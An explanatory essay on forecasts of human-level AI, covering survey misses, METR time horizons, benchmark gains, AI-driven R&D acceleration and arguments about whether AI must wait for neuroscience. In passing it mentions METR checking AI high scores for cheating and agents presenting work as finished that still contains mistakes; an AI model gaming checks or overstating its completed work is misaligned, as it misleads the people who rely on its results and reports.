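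Famous people have repeatedly predicted AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five public predictions, four of them as missed. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its record tells us little about how well ordinary researchers forecast.

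In recent years, surveys and tournaments have mostly underestimated AI progress. Rose Hadshar has described a four-month tournament in 2022 for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute (2025) reported that the tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%.

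Before the panel's spring 2026 survey closed, an AI model had nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of the year. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems by the length of software task they can complete, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

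Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results over 18 months. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but the result was 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

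The AI Impacts respondents may have made the largest error. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The 2054 date was already odd when the respondents gave it, because they also expected machines to beat people at every task by about 2042.

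Todd sits on the panel and argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so these misses suit his case. He also reports that most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI systems score highly on difficult tests but can't yet do everyone's work, and the slower AGI forecasts may be right that this will take longer.

BreezyScroll, in *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, cites research from 2012 in which experts' long-range predictions about AI were no more accurate than other people's. A more basic difficulty, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's accuracy. Nobody can score a predicted date for human-level machine intelligence until it arrives or the date passes. The recent errors are a reason to move the survey dates somewhat earlier, though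 not all the way to next year, given Simon's example.

### Who says centuries

In 2018 the writer Martin Ford published *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 prominent people in AI. He asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, nearly all anonymously, and their average answer was 2099. The earliest date was 2029, from Ray Kurzweil, who repeated it in a 2024 book. The latest was 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

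Later surveys give some probability to longer waits. The range that combines both AI Impacts milestones leaves a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible after 2103 or never. The median expert on the panel also gives a 20% chance that most members won't have agreed by 2100 that AGI exists, which could be because it doesn't exist or because they disagree about whether it does. Both figures include waits of 80 or 100 years, so the probability of a wait of "centuries" must be lower than 20%.

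## Measured AI progress and what is inferred from it

Some forecasters rely on measurements of what AI systems can do rather than on expert opinion. The measurement they use most is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Extending its trend gives dates within a few years, much earlier than the survey medians. The relevance of these dates to human-level machine intelligence depends on how well the tasks represent other work.

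### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to people and to AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. An AI system then tries each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for high scores obtained by cheating.

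AI systems usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each system's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half. If a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

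A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the system itself usually finishes several times faster. Its odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

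### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

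The first five figures come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

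When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other times are estimates. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose horizon could have been from about 3 to 12 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could also be wrong.

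### Extending the line to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was only 3 hours 6 minutes, so it has to double 5.8 times. Counting from May 2026 gives these illustrative dates:

| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
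| 80% | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

The calculation assumes that:

- the starting figures are right, although METR gives the 16 hours only as a minimum
- the doubling time stays constant, with no slowdown from rising costs and no speed-up from AI doing AI research
- each doubling is about as hard as the last
- success on METR's kind of task carries over to projects that last a month

There is some reason to doubt the third assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon in that range may therefore not mean the same gain in ability as a doubling elsewhere.

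*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. It presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products.

People who hand over a month of work usually want better than even odds of success. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a system may have the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If so, its 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is 14 minutes. METR doesn't measure the 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks.

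### Two benchmarks that AI systems caught up with

Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, have also risen quickly. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

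On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). That harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps track of during a game. The 62.7% came from the Foundation's standard harness, so it is the figure to compare with the March score. The Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains research-level problems. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, when the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

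The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, and errors in the first may have lowered the earlier score, but correcting them can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He wrote that Anthropic had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

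### Checkable tasks and real work

Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when software can check whether an attempt succeeded. Software can check this for games, much of mathematics and METR's tasks, but not for most jobs.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the material, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields. And most jobs involve other people and goals a program can't score. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but the horizons were very different and much of the data was weaker.

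On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

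OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In October, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

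The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's data showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. He returned to the question in November with newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the OpenAI figure allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. An expert can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which explains only part of the gap.

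The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents come close to that rate on tasks of two to four hours, so METR's 16 hours is roughly four to eight times their horizon. The agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which makes the 80% horizon very short. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what companies can safely hand over to AI, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

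### How much AI speeds up AI research

The earliest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which speed up the research further. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on whether this was happening. That year, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

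METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

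Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The index behind the assessment covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier growth it uses for comparison may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, are included. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

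Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the staff were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity came with only a twofold gain in the company's progress. Research also depends on computing time and good choices of experiments, so faster individual work doesn't speed up everything equally.

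### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its forecasting model works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a milestone. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
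2. Decide what measurement would mark the milestone, such as an 80% time horizon of one year.
3. Estimate when AI will get there from the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.
4. Let automated research speed up later progress, and estimate when further milestones will arrive.

The second step is largely a guess. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At that rate, the shorter horizon alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

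In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, that the Automated Coder requires a factor of 9, and that uplift minus one doubles every six months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years.

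| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| The whole team, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| The whole team, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

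A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. They infer from the assessment that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

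Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the factor of 1.7. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high, and keeping only the few runs that match doesn't show which. At the low end of METR's range, assuming the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24.

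The extrapolations also aren't independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data. The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The November post puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, however, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the METR report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the trend, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

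### From next year to not by this route

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In September 2026 he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that target wouldn't require AI that can do every other kind of work.

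A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers gives a similar date. The researchers include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Hinton and Bengio don't work for AI companies, so commercial interest can't fully explain such early dates. But the paper's date is also an extrapolation and depends on the same kinds of assumption as the month-of-work calculation.

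Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked several abilities, including a way to keep learning from experience, and that fixing these problems would take about that long. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's failures with experiment planning suggest that some of the gaps remain.

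Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training a model, so companies could increase it greatly without spending much more in total. Once it makes up a large part of the cost, increasing it by the same factor again becomes unaffordable. METR found no bottleneck, which counts somewhat against his view, but it looked only 12 months ahead. If he is right, the doubling time should start to lengthen in 2027, and extrapolations that assume a four-month doubling time will give dates that are too early.

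Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, and to plan with that knowledge. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, and he has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. High scores on software and mathematics don't refute either view, though Astra's score on unfamiliar games is some evidence against Marcus's. Both men think machines could reach human-level intelligence by a different method, so neither gives a reason to expect a wait of centuries.

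## Whether machine intelligence has to wait for brain science

The argument that human-level AI is centuries away assumes that engineers must first copy a brain or understand how one thinks. The simplest reason to believe this assumption is that brains are the only things we know of that have general intelligence. No machine can yet do everything a person can, so engineers who ignore the brain may be missing something essential.

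But a single example shows only that general intelligence is possible. The premise requires that other routes fail, and two groups of researchers have tried to show that they do.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Most AI systems learn from examples of what people have written or done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can produce a human-like mind this way in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

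Her target is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the ones a person might show in situation *s*. She needs a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, for which:

chance that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as *n*, the length of the situation's description, grows. The proof then goes as follows:

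1. Computer scientists already have a problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, that they consider intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. The solver receives data and a promise that either some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on data from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on fresh data.
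3. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 1. So Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades and that present systems are "decoys", which seem human only in undemanding tests. If they are right, the idea that machine intelligence has to wait for brain science gains real support, because learning from behaviour is the main way to build it without understanding the brain.

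*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof has a gap at step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data that can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate quickly. Those patterns include the output of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be as hard as possible to reverse. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

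Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It would then show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs, which they were doing well by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof does establish that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, but computer scientists already accepted this.

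To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is too hard to learn even for a system with suitable built-in assumptions. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that machines can learn it. Children offer some evidence that learning it may be feasible, since they learn a great deal of human behaviour from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could collect. Their brains evolved to help them do this, but that only means suitable built-in assumptions exist.

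### Systems that may be too complex to model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because computers run mathematical models, and nobody can make an adequate model of a system as complex as a person living among other people.

Their argument relies on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances:

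average across players = (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 per round

typical growth for one player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 per round

If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average is about $13,150, because a few become very rich. The typical player ends with about 52 cents, so the average is little help in predicting any one player's result.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, because people and their surroundings keep changing. Machine learning relies on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. If that never holds, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

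People often reply that a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This objection applies only to copying a brain particle by particle. Most researchers who want to emulate a brain expect to need far less detail, and building a different kind of machine doesn't require a model of the brain.

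"No guarantee" also does not imply "impossible". The weather never repeats itself exactly, yet computer models make useful forecasts several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work, and a machine might do a person's job with a partial model of the world, as people have to.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from continually renewed, unfamiliar material will show that machines are unintelligent. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, although the games are much simpler than ordinary life. Their criticism of benchmarks is better supported. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. But they concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

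Even if their argument were right, it wouldn't support a wait of centuries. It would rule out brain emulation as well as AI, so progress in neuroscience would make no difference.

### Birds and aeroplanes

People who think machine intelligence doesn't have to wait for brain science often compare AI with flight. For centuries, birds, bats and insects were the only known examples of powered flight, and many inventors tried to copy their flapping wings. The Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 with fixed wings and a propeller.

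Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings in a similar way. They also tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel to measure lift and drag. They needed to know something about how wings work, but not how a bird's muscles and nerves produce flight. In 1996, biologists were still working out how insects stay in the air when Charles Ellington and colleagues described a swirl of air above a hawkmoth's wings that gives it extra lift.

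The comparison with flight shows that engineers can match a natural ability before scientists explain how animals do it, but not that they will do so with intelligence. Flight is one ability with a clear test, while human-level intelligence covers thousands of tasks, some of which are hard to score. Aeroplanes still can't land on a branch as birds do, and AI could likewise surpass people at many tasks and remain worse at others.

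Language models are a closer comparison because they already do some of the work expected of human-level machine intelligence, such as solving research-level mathematics problems. Most use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 to improve machine translation. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct answer more likely. Engineers built these models without a wiring map of the brain or a theory of consciousness, and they still can't fully explain how the trained models work.

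Language models depend on human brains indirectly, because they learn from text that people wrote. They have copied many of the products of human thought without copying the process. This may leave gaps where people rarely write down what they know, such as how to tie a shoelace by feel.

In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls language models "language processors" and says we shouldn't expect them to think. The article adds that they lack perception, memory and navigation. This description fits the early text-only models better than current systems, many of which can interpret images and use software tools.

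### What AI has taken from neuroscience

AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour since the field began. ENS-PSL's *Understanding and building AI systems* credits research on human learning and decision-making with a major role in AI, from early expert systems to deep networks. The artificial neuron comes from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described brain cells as simple logical switches.

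Convolution, a method for recognising images, has one of the clearest biological origins. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, each in a small part of the visual field. Other cells keep responding when the edge moves slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with layers modelled on both kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise an edge separately at each position. In 2012 a much larger network of this kind won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and helped start the current boom in AI.

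Reinforcement learning came from psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions:

error = reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)

*V* is the program's estimate of future reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a monkey gets one drop of juice shortly after a light comes on, and γ is close to 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so the error when it arrives is about 1. Once the monkey has learned that juice follows the light, the surprise comes when the light turns on, and the juice produces an error of about 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

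In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error signal in temporal-difference learning. Their activity rises after an unexpected reward and falls when an expected one doesn't come. An algorithm inspired by animal behaviour helped neuroscientists explain the activity of these neurons.

AI has taken several important ideas from neuroscience, but they were general principles that researchers could state in a few lines, and the main ones are decades old. None required a complete account of how brains think. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all modern networks, has no confirmed equivalent in the brain.

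### What advocates of brain-inspired AI think is missing

Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that AI still needs neuroscience. Zador's co-authors included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Konrad Kording, who also co-wrote the microprocessor study. They focused less on chess and language, which appeared late in evolution, than on the ability to move around and cope with a changing environment, which humans share with other animals. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" that compares artificial animals with real ones. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

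They also want machines that use less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centres that train leading AI models use many millions of times as much. Minai (2023) adds in *Deep Intelligence* that animals learn quickly and throughout their lives, while AI training is slow and depends on huge amounts of data collected beforehand.

In 2019, Zador had suggested one reason for the difference. Animals are born with much of their brain wiring already in place, so they don't have to learn everything from experience. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits of information, less than one bit for every 10,000 connections in the brain. That is too little to list each connection, so the genome must contain compact rules for growing them. If researchers discovered those rules, they might be able to build machines that learn as quickly as animals do.

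Robots are still clumsy compared with squirrels, and AI models learn much less efficiently than children. This is good evidence that current AI lacks something brains have, but it doesn't show that engineers can get it only from neuroscience. They might find another solution, or make up for the inefficiency with more data and electricity. And if neuroscience does supply the missing idea, it could be a single principle as simple as convolution, which engineers could use without a complete explanation of the mind.

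### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. They need a rough estimate of how much computation the brain does, but they don't need to know how the brain does it.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of making this estimate. One starts with signals at synapses. He put the number of spikes arriving at synapses in a human brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each:

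10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that the task needs more than 10²¹.

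Carlsmith's central estimate is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's for an emulation that tracks spikes and synapses, and a ten-millionth of theirs for one that also tracks ion channels. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, while Carlsmith asked only what it would take to match the brain's abilities. One Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Nobody has written a program that makes one such chip as capable as a person, so computing power alone is not enough.

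Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when "transformative AI", with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. Her method had four steps:

1. Use the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
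3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could afford each year, from chip prices and budgets.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that training needs 10³³ operations with 2020 algorithms and that a project in 2020 could afford 10²⁴. If better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets together close the gap by a factor of ten every three years, the date is:

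2020 + 3 × log₁₀(10³³ / 10²⁴) = 2020 + 27 = 2047

If each factor of ten takes two years instead, the date is 2038. If it takes four, the date is 2056.

Cotra didn't know which feature of biology was the right guide to training, so she combined estimates based on several. The smallest used the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years at Carlsmith's rate. The largest used all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The combined estimate gave a median date of around 2050.

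### How these forecasts have fared

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10¹³ operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers by 2030. Supercomputers reached it by 2002, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 had passed it by 2020. His hardware forecast was right, and even somewhat cautious, but machines did not reach human-level intelligence when they reached that speed.

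Cotra's lowest estimate, which she expected to be too low and gave little weight, has also been a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 20 times the computation of a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 was far from able to do every human job.

Her main forecast was probably too late. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI had improved faster than she expected. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but a 2024 study by Epoch AI found that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s, and recommend that independent researchers test the models behind these forecasts as rigorously as they test climate models.

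The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the approach was unsound, because brains and computers use computation too differently for us to infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. The spread between Cotra's estimates supports him, since the difference between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations amounts to 51 years at a growth rate of tenfold every three years. Still, her forecast date moved a decade closer in two years because of progress in AI, without any comparable advance in brain science. That is hard to explain if AI has to wait for neuroscience.

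### AI as a tool for copying brains

AI could bring emulation closer rather than depend on it. Software already does most of the tracing of neurons in brain images. AI can also help fit models. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network of five to eight layers to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, at millisecond resolution. The network copied a model rather than a living cell, but the same approach could help researchers turn recordings into usable models of real neurons. AI systems could also choose which experiments to run next and control the laboratory equipment.

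These possibilities are one reason to expect human-level AI before human emulation. Another is that AI companies have far more money and staff than brain emulation projects. AI is also useful before it reaches human level, so revenue from it can fund further development, while a half-finished emulation is worth much less. Even the optimists quoted earlier put human emulation a few decades away, and many forecasts for human-level AI are shorter.

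Emulation would probably still take a while after human-level AI arrived, because much of the work is physical. Researchers have to stain and image the tissue, and cultured human neurons need one to three months to mature before they are useful for studying how synapses change. A careful team would also emulate at least one mouse brain before destroying a human brain to scan it.

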